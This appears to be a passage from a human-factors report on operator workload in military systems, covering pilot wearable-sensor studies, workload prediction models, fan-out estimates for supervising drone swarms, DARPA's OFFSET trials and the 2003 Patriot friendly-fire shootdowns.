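That figure comes from *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress During Real Flight* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). It is one of the few studies to test wearable sensors in flight on pilots whose data was not used to train the software. Thirty-five pilots flew a Cessna 172 with an instructor, wearing a wristband and a chest strap. After the take-off, a steep turn, a stall and the landing, they rated their workload and stress from 0 to 10.

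The researchers trained classifiers, which are programs that use labelled examples to sort new recordings into categories. The classifiers had to identify whether a pilot had found a manoeuvre harder than expected from his usual ratings and other pilots' ratings of the same manoeuvre. The researchers scored them using macro F1, which weights the "high" and "low" categories equally. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing on evenly divided cases scores about 0.5.

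| Test | Workload | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot absent from the training data | 0.598 | 0.607 |
| The same, with a stricter check on the program's settings | 0.561 | 0.606 |
| A pilot present in the training data | 0.791 | 0.853 |

The scores for new pilots were above chance, but far too low to rely on for a decision about one operator. Even the scores for familiar pilots probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers cut each recording into overlapping 30-second pieces, so almost the same data could appear in both training and testing. When they trained on some of a pilot's manoeuvres and tested on another, the results were unstable, though with only four manoeuvres per pilot this was a weak test of whether the method carries over to a new task. The study did not test whether a calibration would still work on another day, and it might not, because baselines shift.

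The pilots' ratings also show how fear can confuse measurements of workload. Workload was highest during landing, but stress was highest during the stall. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.63, so they often rose together but were not the same. Xu and colleagues think the most likely near-term use of load measurement is in debriefing after a flight.

Studies that use EEG in simulators tend to report better figures. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft and EEG* lists one that reached 82.6% on pilots outside the training data. Another, with ten pilots, reached 86% in separating normal, low-workload and high-workload states, and a third, with seven pilots, reached 75% across four mental states. Ranking these results directly would be misleading, because guessing is right a quarter of the time with four equally common categories and half the time with two.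 Electrodes also undergo much less movement and vibration in a simulator than in flight. But Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring pilots' mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression*, recorded 22 pilots in real aircraft with six dry electrodes, so collecting EEG in a cockpit is feasible.

Two other studies suggest that body sensors may not be the best source of information. Chan and colleagues describe an F-16 simulator study in which 14 experienced pilots reported more mental effort as the mission went on, but EEG, heart rate and skin conductance together explained only 2.2% of the variation in their ratings. They add that the parts of the mission may have been too similar for the sensors to separate. *Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction* describes a model for professional helicopter pilots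 in realistic simulated flights. Given one moment of high load and one of low load, it would rank them correctly about 84% of the time. Data on how the aircraft was being operated predicted workload better than the pilots' physiological signals did. For an operator at a desk, a count of open alerts and unanswered messages might work better than a wristband and would be less intrusive.

Published figures also depend on what the researchers treated as the right answer. Xu and colleagues used pilots' ratings. *Pilot mental workload analysis in the A320 traffic pattern based on HRV* (Yuan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used flight performance scores from simulated airliner circuits. *Towards fNIRS foundation models* (2026) collects public brain recordings, including those of 35 young adults with no flying experience and 14 airline pilots, who all flew a simulator while doing a memory exercise called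 the n-back. They listened to a series of items and compared each with one heard up to three places earlier. The researchers knew how hard the exercise was because they had set it. A classifier trained on such data may learn to detect a memory exercise but still fail to detect the load on a pilot who has a confusing radar picture.

Even a fairly accurate detector could be a nuisance if overload is rare. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 50 minutes out of 1,000, and a detector flags 80% of those minutes but also 20% of the others. It would flag 40 minutes correctly and 190 wrongly, so about five in six alerts would be false. False alerts matter most when a machine would use them to take over some of the operator's work.

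### Calculating load before a system exists

Designers can use predictive task models to compare control rooms that exist only on paper. Questionnaires and sensors can't be used at this stage because they need somebody doing the job, or at least a simulator, and by the time a prototype exists, major changes are expensive. To build a model, the designer lists what an operator will do and when, estimates the demands of each task, and calculates when too many demands coincide.

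The VACP method scores each task for visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor (controlled movement) demand, then adds the scores of simultaneous tasks within each category. If watching one video feed scores 4 for vision and the designer has set a ceiling of 7, watching two at once scores 8, and the model predicts overload. A related method, W/Index, follows Wickens's theory by adding a penalty for tasks that compete for the same mental resources.

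Cain points out that neither method lets the simulated operator postpone or reassign work, as real people do, so the predictions can be unrealistic. A real operator would look at the feeds in turn. The model would be wrong about the overload and would leave out the real consequence, that she would miss whatever happened on the feed she was not watching.

Two later models deal with time more directly. The IP (information processing) model treats workload as time pressure, calculated the same way as utilisation. A change of strategy can lower the figure by reducing the processing needed. The POP (Prediction of Operator Performance) model starts from DRAWS ratings of single tasks and estimates how people would rate them in combination. When Cain reviewed the models, POP had predicted such ratings well in laboratory studies but had not been validated in the field. Researchers had tested the IP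 model only on a simplified air-traffic task.

All of these calculations depend on the designer's list of tasks. If the list omits the time an operator spends working out why the software marked an empty field as a vehicle, the predicted load won't include it. Predictions are most useful for comparing designs that share the same assumptions, and least reliable for new automation that will change the job in ways nobody has yet observed.

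### Why the measures disagree

Some disagreement between measures comes from error, such as a loose electrode or a misread scale. Much of it would remain even with perfect instruments, because the measures capture different parts of the process that links a task's demands to the operator's results. Suppose the number of vehicles on the screen doubles. One operator tries harder, finds them all and reports a heavy load. Another decides to ignore the smaller vehicles, misses a third of the total and reports a moderate load. The first operator appears more overloaded if judged by ratings, but less so if judged by performance.

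Monitoring produces a different conflict, because a task model will predict a low load for a quiet watch even when the operator is failing at it. Which measures work also depends on the kind of demand. In flight-simulator experiments that Cain describes, Wierwille and his colleagues varied one demand at a time. When they made the aircraft harder to control, they judged only 5 of 20 measures suitable, and only 3 of those changed consistently in one direction as the load rose. When they increased the perceptual demands, 7 of 14 measures responded.

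How to respond when workload measures disagree is partly a philosophical question. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) discusses "operational" and "representational" solutions. On the operational view, workload is whatever a specified procedure measures, and the procedure is justified if it is useful. On the representational view, a good measure should represent something in the operator's mind, so persistent disagreement suggests that some measures are poor or that there is more than one thing to measure.

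A military buyer can act on the operational view more easily, provided the contract names the procedure and explains what the result predicts. A requirement for "low workload" would let a supplier choose the most favourable measure. Using several measures helps only if the buyer decides in advance what to do when they conflict. For example, if operators rate a new display as comfortable but miss more vehicles, the missed vehicles should probably count for more.

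### The dispute over a red line

Decades of research have not produced accepted limits for when an operator's mental workload is too high or too low. *In search of the redline* calls both limits "elusive" and reports no real consensus on what mental workload is, despite wide agreement on the main ways to measure it.

A fixed line is hard to draw partly because capacity differs between people and changes with sleep and training. The same paper puts forward a theory of "malleable attentional resources", in which a person's attention shrinks when a task demands little of it. If that is right, an operator who has had a quiet hour has less capacity available when several vehicles suddenly appear, and a load she would have managed during a busy shift could be too much. The paper also says that the theory, and perhaps underload in general, may apply only to automation, though that would still affect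 many military operators.

According to an older theory, performance is best at a moderate level of arousal and worse on either side, like an upside-down U. The National Research Council's *Stress and Cognitive Workload* calls this untestable and objects that it explains results only after the fact. If soldiers do badly, a researcher can say that they were too aroused or not aroused enough, but this does not help a platoon leader predict how his soldiers will perform.

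There is some evidence of a sharp limit within particular tasks. Szalma and Teo (2012) found that accuracy fell as demand rose, with a steep drop at the highest levels. But the overall pattern did not fully match the theory they were testing, and the level of demand at which accuracy collapsed on one laboratory task cannot be applied to a targeting desk.

Defenders of practical thresholds reply that engineers do not need one number for every job. Designers have to decide whether a cockpit is acceptable, and certification may require them to measure workload. The VACP method's ceilings were rather arbitrary and its arithmetic open to challenge, yet Cain judged that it had helped designers find places where a system might overburden its users. A single threshold could even work for every job if errors generally depended on time pressure alone, as the IP model assumes. A utilisation above 1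 would then mark overload. Thresholds can also be set separately for each person. The classifier in *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), a cockpit guidance system, takes account of pilots' own capacity when labelling them as underloaded, optimal or overloaded.

There is a strong case for local thresholds, provided the people who set them say what they are protecting. Suppose that trained operators in a trial miss 4% of vehicles with four feeds and 12% with five. A buyer who will accept 5% can set the limit at four and use a secondary task to check that operators still have spare capacity. The choice of 5% is a judgement about how much harm a missed vehicle could do, and the UK's goal of manageable load doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. The limit applies only to the conditions of the trial. Night shifts, less experienced operators or a software update could change the error rates, so the buyer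 would have to test again.

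## How many uncrewed systems one person can supervise

In its 2018 concept note, the UK Ministry of Defence estimated that one person could handle four or five uncrewed systems individually, or 80 or more if they behaved as a single swarm. Both figures appear in a short box on mental capacity and "spans of command", and both depend heavily on what the operator has to do.

The lower figure comes from trials in 2016 by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a government research agency, and QinetiQ, a British defence company. Operators actively engaged with up to four or five systems at once, provided no single system needed concentrated attention. When one task became much more demanding, the other systems received far less attention. The ministry considered that one person could sustainably watch four video feeds from drones circling areas of interest. Flying one drone through complex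 terrain while avoiding threats would take all of an operator's attention, and she would ignore the other systems whether she meant to or not.

The condition is more useful than the number, because an operator can keep up with four feeds that each need 10 seconds of viewing a minute, but not with four that each need 20. The ministry did not report how many operators took part in the trials, how long they worked or what they missed, so a buyer could not use "four or five" as a specification.

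In the same box, the ministry cited, alongside these trials, the limits of working memory and an Army rule that a commander should have no more than five subordinate groups. The numbers are similar, but the Army rule is weak evidence of how many drones one person can supervise. A subordinate group has a leader who can notice a problem, deal with it and explain it afterwards, while a drone operator has to do most of that herself.

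### The claim about swarms of 80

According to the ministry, trials had shown that operators could effectively control 80 or more drones if the swarm looked like one entity to them. Its footnote cites a chapter by Lewis, Polvichai and colleagues, *Scaling-up Human Control for Large UAV Teams*, dated 2004 in the footnote and 2006 by the publisher. The chapter is about wide area search munitions, a cross between a drone and a weapon. Its abstract suggests that these could do reconnaissance, search, damage assessment or radio relay. The abstract does not mention a trial, operators or a swarm of 80, so it is weak support for the ministry's claim.

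The first wide-area search munition needed very little supervision. *Scaling up wide-area-search-munition teams* (2009) describes it as a miniature aircraft with a turbojet that ran for up to 30 minutes, a laser radar and target-recognition software. In the original design, each one flew a preprogrammed search pattern until it found a target or ran out of fuel. One person could launch a great many without being overloaded, because the operator would have almost nothing to do afterwards. It is harder to show that one person can control a swarm effectively, since the operator must also be able to change what it does when the situation changes.

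Still, the claim has a sound idea behind it. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, classify human-robot tasks by how complex the control is. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to tell a swarm to search a valley. If the drones divide up the valley themselves, the order takes 20 seconds whether there are 8 drones or 80. If she has to give each drone its own route, at 20 seconds each, 80 drones take nearly 27 minutes. If she also has to make sure that no two routes conflict, she has 28 pairs to check with 8 drones and 3,160 with 80.

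Some of the same researchers later tested people who had to direct robots individually. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009) report that people who steered robots by setting points on a route in a search-and-rescue task were at or over their limits with 12. They then gave pairs of operators 24 robots. Pairs who took 12 robots each searched a slightly larger area than pairs who shared all 24, but did not find more victims. Sharing did not let two people do more on this task, although the ministry had hoped that a shared pool of machines would make a force more adaptable.

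The number also depends on what "supervise" means. In other experiments, an experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 drones with moderate automation, but could manage the missions and payloads of only three.

### The fan-out estimate

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can supervise at a required level of performance the "fan-out". A common way to estimate it is:

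fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a system can be left alone before its performance falls too far. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to attend to it. Suppose a drone can fly safely alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention. During those 60 seconds, the operator can attend to four other such drones for 15 seconds each, and so can supervise five in total.

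Now suppose that each interaction also involves 15 seconds of waiting. The waiting goes under the line, because she can't help another drone until she has finished with this one:

fan-out = 60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 3

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* divides the delays that operators cause into three kinds. A drone may wait while the operator works out what it is doing and decides how to respond, while she helps another drone, or because she has lost track of the situation and doesn't realise it needs attention. In a simulation of identical, independent drones, including these delays cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, enough to reduce a prediction of twelve to four. Loss of situation awareness caused most of the delay.

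A faster radio link or a quicker menu would therefore not reduce the largest source of delay. Alarms might help more, because in the drone experiment by Wickens, Dixon and Chang they made pilots much quicker to notice faults.

Distrust of unreliable automation also lowers the fan-out, because an operator who doubts a drone goes back to check it sooner, which shortens the neglect time in the formula. The ministry warned about this distrust based on Dixon and Wickens's 2003 analysis. The table applies the formula to several versions of the example.

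| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time, with any waiting | Drones per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones circle a quiet area | 60 s | 15 s | 5 |
| Each interaction includes 15 s of waiting | 60 s | 30 s | 3 |
| The operator doubts the drones and checks each after 20 s | 20 s | 15 s | 2 |
| She doubts them and needs 25 s for each check | 20 s | 25 s | 1 |
| A drone in difficult terrain needs constant steering | 0 s | 15 s | 1 |

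The last row corresponds to the ministry's warning about complex terrain. When a drone has no neglect time, the operator can supervise only that drone.

A fan-out of five is also a poor design target. If each drone needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention in every 75, five drones take up all 75 seconds, a utilisation of 1, and leave her no time to answer the radio or think about the mission. To keep her busy for no more than 70% of the time, a designer can give her at most three drones, which take up 60%.

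Drones also don't need help at regular intervals. If all five need her at once, the last one waits a minute, although the average load is no higher than before. The formula also works best when the vehicles are alike, and a slow ground robot and a fast aircraft are unlikely to have the same neglect time. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, identified a critical need for research on people who control mixed types.

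Fan-out also doesn't measure how well the job gets done. Crandall and Cummings (2007) wanted measures that could predict both the right number of robots for a team and the team's effectiveness, and compared the measures' predictions with data from a user study. An operator can manage several robots without the team being effective. For example, she might keep five drones flying safely but miss most of what their cameras show.

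### Networked soldiers in the field

The US Army's Cognitive Impact Study looked at soldiers who had to watch for an armed enemy, which operators at a desk do not usually have to do. Bowman and Thomas (2009), in *Cognitive Impact of a C4ISR Tactical Network*, describe how 39 soldiers formed two reconnaissance platoons and a company headquarters. They scouted against people playing a scripted enemy. Both platoons had small ground robots and received information from aircraft and ground sensors. One platoon could share pictures from its robot over the network. In the other, only the robot's operator saw the pictures, and he had to describe them by voice.

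After each mission the soldiers filled in the NASA Task Load Index. Their average ratings were in the middle of the scale.

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Leaders | Other soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 52.2 | 43.5 |
| Physical demand | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| Time pressure | 52.4 | 47.6 |
| Effort | 58.9 | 56.7 |
| Frustration | 57.2 | 56.8 |

Leaders reported more mental demand, which makes sense because they operated communications devices as well as leading. The overall difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Bowman and Thomas called the scores high, though they had no threshold to judge them by.

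The soldiers' reports about the enemy were accurate but slow. The network received a report an average of 371 seconds after the time written on it. Human work took up at least two minutes of this, because soldiers radioed what they had seen to the platoon sergeant, who combined the information and wrote the report. In one case, a platoon warned the other that the enemy had escaped from a village about two miles away, but enemy vehicles were already close to the second platoon when the message arrived. Compared with these delays, the 15 seconds of waiting in the fan-out example looks optimistic.

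Sharing pictures over the network did not clearly improve a platoon's performance. The networked platoon's reports scored medium or high for detail 92% of the time, against 88.5% for the other platoon, a difference too small to mean much. The networked platoon's members seemed much less satisfied with their performance, scoring it 53 out of 100 against 74. But if the soldiers used NASA's standard form, on which lower performance scores are better, they were the more satisfied group. The comparison was also uneven, because Army specialists playing hackers mostly attacked the networked platoon, and its wrist-worn displays often failed.

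Bowman and Thomas concluded that the technology improved tactical decisions but made soldiers less aware of their immediate surroundings. They based this on field observations and the soldiers' own ratings of workload and frustration. The span of control for soldiers on foot therefore needs to leave them some attention for their own safety. If the operator in the fan-out example must look up from her display for a third of the time, she can supervise three drones instead of five.

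In *Robotic Autonomous Systems*, Tharrett, Pittaluga and colleagues (2020) reached a similar view while studying equipment for US special operations forces. They argue that a clumsy interface distracts the operator from the battlefield and makes a drone swarm less useful. They recommend measuring overload during training and adjusting the training to each person.

### One commander and more than 100 vehicles

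Much larger numbers come from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) gives the programme's goal as launching 250 air and ground vehicles from a small area. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) uses OFFSET field exercises at US Army urban training sites to study whether one person could supervise a mixed swarm without being taxed "to the breaking point". Another team took its system to urban training ranges over four years, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a late experiment in which that team tried to have a single operator command more than 150 vehicles.

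Oregon State University, where Adams works, explains that the commander directed the 100 vehicles by choosing a "play", much as a quarterback does in American football, and could then make small adjustments. The software turned the play into instructions for the vehicles, so nobody steered them by hand. This is the ministry's idea of a swarm that appears as one entity, and it makes the number of vehicles a poor guide to workload. A commander who runs five plays with 20 vehicles in each has to keep track of five things, about as many as the operators did in the British trials.

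The commanders rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the final exercise, which had more than 100 vehicles, the researchers also estimated workload from sensors on the commanders' bodies. Adams says in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the estimates often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time.

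The headline is fair only if supervision can include frequent short periods of overload, and that depends on what happens during them. If each of 100 vehicles needs help once an hour on average, about five will need it in any three minutes. A parked ground robot can probably wait, but an aircraft running low on battery may not be able to. A workload rating every ten minutes could also miss a short overload, which is a good reason to add sensors despite their weaknesses.

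OFFSET is still stronger evidence than a desk-based simulation with volunteers, because it used real vehicles and trained commanders outdoors among buildings. Adams told her university that the results showed a single person could deploy such a swarm in a built-up area. She helped lead one of the teams that built the technology, so an independent trial would increase confidence in the result.

A swarm also becomes harder to treat as one entity when part of it goes wrong. Brown studied congestion that blocked vehicles from completing their assigned tactics. To find out why half a play has stalled, a commander may need to look at individual vehicles, and the work then grows with the number that are stuck. A trial in which most plays run smoothly could therefore overstate how many vehicles one person can supervise when more of them stall.

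### When the swarm changes size

Real swarms also gain and lose members during a mission as drones fail or move to other jobs. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to these changes. Thirty-four volunteers recruited online watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and the volunteer had to say what colour it was and rate the workload from 1 to 7. The colour question tested how many moving objects people could keep track of. Operators might not need to do this themselves, because a real system could often report a lost drone automatically.

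Sixteen people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, with the number changing by at most two between clips. Whether the swarm had just grown or shrunk barely affected accuracy, but it did affect difficulty ratings. People tended to find a swarm at least as hard after a small decrease as after no change, and about as easy or easier after a small increase. Hunt and colleagues call the effect of a decrease "workload residue" and think the small increases eased people in gradually.

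The other 18 people saw swarms of 8 to 24 drones and changes of up to 16. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight and improved when it shrank by eight. The differences in reported workload largely disappeared with these larger changes, perhaps because a sudden change made people start afresh. Several volunteers said large increases surprised them or made them panic.

Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers add drones a few at a time and use larger changes in the number of drones to clear workload left over from earlier. Adding drones gradually seems sensible, but deliberately startling an operator with a large increase is harder to justify because accuracy fell after such increases. Removing many drones at once would avoid that loss of accuracy, but a commander may need those drones.

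The effects were modest, the groups were small, and no one had to watch for longer than a few seconds at a time. Hunt and colleagues also point out that in practice machines can do most of the monitoring, leaving the operator to assign tasks and deal with new problems. Their study supports varying the number of drones during a trial, because an operator who can manage 20 drones from the start may do worse when a swarm of 12 suddenly becomes 20. They also consider it impractical to set one limit for every swarm, because fan-out varies so much with the task, the interface and the behaviour of the drones.

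### From directing a swarm to approving attacks

Most of these trials measured how well people could move vehicles, search an area or notice a change. The results can show that an operator has no capacity left to judge an attack. If moving the swarm already fills her time, she will assess any target late or hurriedly. But the results can't show that an operator with spare capacity would judge well.

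The main difficulty is that a commander can direct many drones as a group but has to assess each target separately. One order can send 100 drones to search a town, because it doesn't matter much which drone takes which street. If the drones report 30 possible targets, each one is a separate place with different people in it. Suppose a proper review takes three minutes. The 30 reviews take 90 minutes, whether the reports came from 10 drones or 100. If the reports all arrive within an hour, the commander's utilisation is 1.5 before any other work is counted. A swarm that is better at finding targets adds to this load.

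An operator who sends a drone down the wrong street can usually call it back, but she can't reverse a strike. A designer might therefore accept some routing errors in exchange for a larger swarm. For approving attacks, the required level of performance in the definition of fan-out would have to be much higher, so each person could supervise fewer systems.

In a laboratory experiment, each operator supervised four highly automated drones that had to destroy a list of targets within a time limit. The experimenters varied how much the software decided. At the highest level, called management by exception, the software went ahead unless the operator stopped it. This level produced the best results on several measures, but drones also destroyed friendly targets more often. Experimenters who measured only speed or the number of targets destroyed could have recommended this level without noticing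 the increase in friendly fire.

The weapons in the chapter behind the ministry's figure of 80 both search for targets and attack them. Carretta, Warfield and Patzek (2009), in *Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions*, describe a later version of the idea, in which the munitions coordinate with one another and with human operators. If an operator commands such a swarm as a single entity, an order to search a valley could also authorise attacks on anything the software recognises as a target there. Her workload would be low because she would not be judging each target herself. To find out how many of these weapons she could supervise while still judging each target, a trial would have to give her real and false targets, let her refuse an attack, and record both her wrong approvals and the time she took.

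## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two coalition aircraft. On 23 March they destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both crew members, and on 2 April they destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The UK's 2018 concept note drew on Patriot incidents when it warned about automation that leaves the hardest problems for people to solve.

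A Patriot battery has a radar that tracks objects, a computer that classifies them and launchers that fire at them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, says engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are more likely to be misidentified, so the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because intercepting a ballistic missile takes too many steps in too little time for people to control each one.

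### The Tornado

At 2.48 in the morning, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams were flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, according to the Royal Air Force. On the ground, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF Board of Inquiry found. The Patriot crew's radar display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight towards them. The system sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, but got no response. The track now met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, just after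 the pilot had begun his descent.

The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile because of its descent. The Board thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

CBS-11, a Texas television station with a news team among the Patriot units, reported instead that both aircraft had shown up as ballistic missiles. The Board's account of the Tornado shootdown is more reliable, because the Board had witness statements from British and American personnel and shared information with the US Army's investigators.

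### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody brought a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front also registered a missile, and its crew decided that the battery was its target. Each report made the operators "increasingly confident" in the others.

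The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only meant to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot in the rush. According to The Washington Post, the centre ordered the launch outright. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the official summary, which is closer to Hawley's account. According to the summary, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", two missiles launched, and staff had not followed the proper procedure for reaching that status.

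None of these accounts gives the time the operators had. Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* reproduces a US Army briefing that puts the whole flight of a short-range Iraqi missile at about three to four minutes. The operators would have had only part of that, because the missile must first rise above the radar's horizon. White's father told reporters that his son had less than ten seconds after he saw the launch.

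The accounts also differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command concluded that operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and says no missile was there. The interceptor's seeker, searching for a missile, found the F/A-18 instead.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggested a mechanism that could fit both versions. If two Patriot radars illuminate the same aircraft, one can pick up the other's echo and register the delay as extra distance. A delay of a tenth of a millisecond would place a false target about 15 kilometres beyond the real aircraft, and its apparent speed and descent could resemble a ballistic missile's. Postol called this an informed guess. If he was right, the agreement between the batteries was weak confirmation, because their radars were helping to create the error.

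### Boredom, trust and one minute of panic

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thought the shootdowns had been "waiting to happen".

Automation gave Patriot operators less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to monitor during long watches. Bainbridge had described twenty years earlier how badly people do this kind of monitoring, and Hawley adds that staying alert is hard and sometimes stressful work.

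After 1991 the Army was proud of Patriot and came to rely on its automatic mode, and operators learned to trust it. The Army cut operators' training and staffed crews with less experienced people. Its own board of inquiry later criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. An operator could pass by following the procedure correctly, without having to ask whether the symbol on the screen was wrong. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic.

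When the symbol appeared, the operators had to exercise judgement that neither the watch nor the training had prepared them for. They had about a minute to work out what was happening in the sky, decide whether the computer was right and act. Hawley calls this a scramble to get "back into the loop".

A lower average workload would not have helped. Suppose a crew's routine checks take six minutes of every hour, a utilisation of 0.1. When a missile symbol appears, the crew needs three minutes to compare the track with known flight routes, question headquarters and agree what to do, but has only one, so utilisation jumps to 3. Better software that halves the routine checks would lower the day's average from about 0.1 to about 0.05, but utilisation in that minute would still be 3. The crew may also be less prepared for it, having had even less reason to follow what was happening.

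The Army could have reduced the overload only by cutting the work needed in that minute or giving crews more time to do it. For example, a crew that already knows which friendly aircraft are due to land has less to find out. Keeping operators involved in the earlier watch might also help, though it would raise their average load.

### What the crew could have changed

Hawley's diagnosis is one of several competing explanations. The UK defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" for the loss of the Tornado. The table lists the main problems the RAF Board found. The last column gives a judgement on whether the Patriot crew could have corrected each one in the minute they had.

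| Problem | What the Board found | Could the crew have corrected it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning | No |
| The battery's IFF | It lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used | No |
| Classification rules | They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the known Iraqi threat | No |
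| Communications | The battery's own equipment was still in transit from the US, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbour | Partly, by asking over the relay |
| Flight routes | Planners had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were | No |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system | Partly, by waiting |

The equipment faults matter most in explaining why the computer showed a missile. The Board concluded that a reply on Mode 4, the encrypted IFF signal, would have prevented both the classification and the attack. Greater vigilance could not have produced that reply. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly across the war and was puzzled that nobody had fixed a weakness well known from exercises. In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot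 missile friendly fire problems* (2003), a former Pentagon testing chief says that tests had exposed communications problems in identifying friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s.

The workload account is better at explaining why nobody corrected the computer, but it needs qualifying. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol and responded in time, as their training required, rather than missing it as a drowsy operator might. It is also unclear whether they were bored. CBS-11 reported rising tension among the soldiers before the invasion and hundreds of false missile tracks. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), its reporter Robert Riggs described operators wondering whether a target was real or "a figment of a computer's imagination". Some operators evidently doubted the system, but they could do little to settle those doubts with only a minute to decide and no wider picture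 of the airspace.

No inquiry seems to have measured how hard the crews were working, and General Vane's 23 hours and 59 minutes was a figure of speech. Hawley's evidence is his long experience of Patriot, the research on automation and an assessment he led afterwards. His case is stronger because he had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about relying on the automatic mode. One of the investigators told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened". Hawley is more modest, and thinks researchers can predict the kinds of error people will make, but not when or how often.

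Time pressure explains more in the F/A-18 case, because the tactical director had to remember a setting on other units' equipment while he believed a missile was on its way. But poor design made his mistake possible, because the standby procedure, which was meant to give people a second look, turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. With a separate command for firing, he would not have had to remember the setting.

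The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the evidence against the track looked much clearer afterwards. The Washington Post reported that Central Command eventually decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Too few missiles for so much trust

The automatic approach also had successes. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, and none caused damage or deaths, though one might have got through if crews had hesitated every time.

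The Board objected that the approach suited a heavy missile attack, while this war had only nine such missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. Even if the system misclassified only one flight in 4,000 as a missile, it would produce about ten false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. An operator who trusted every alarm would be wrong more than half the time.

The error rate also depends on whether the shootdowns are compared with engagements or with flights. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) reports 11 engagements by US Patriot units, so the two shootdowns were 18% of them. They amounted to about one per 20,000 coalition flights. The smaller figure helps explain why crews had learned to trust the system, but 18% is the relevant rate for someone deciding whether to fire.

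### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a battery to ask permission. Patriot units made no more launches in that phase of the war, and fortunately there were no more incoming missiles to stop. The restrictions were still in place in 2017. The National Interest's *Fact* reports that commanders also barred fully automatic launcher settings and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF.

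In Britain, the commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a check on each aircraft's IFF after take-off. Both measures address causes outside a Patriot operator's control.

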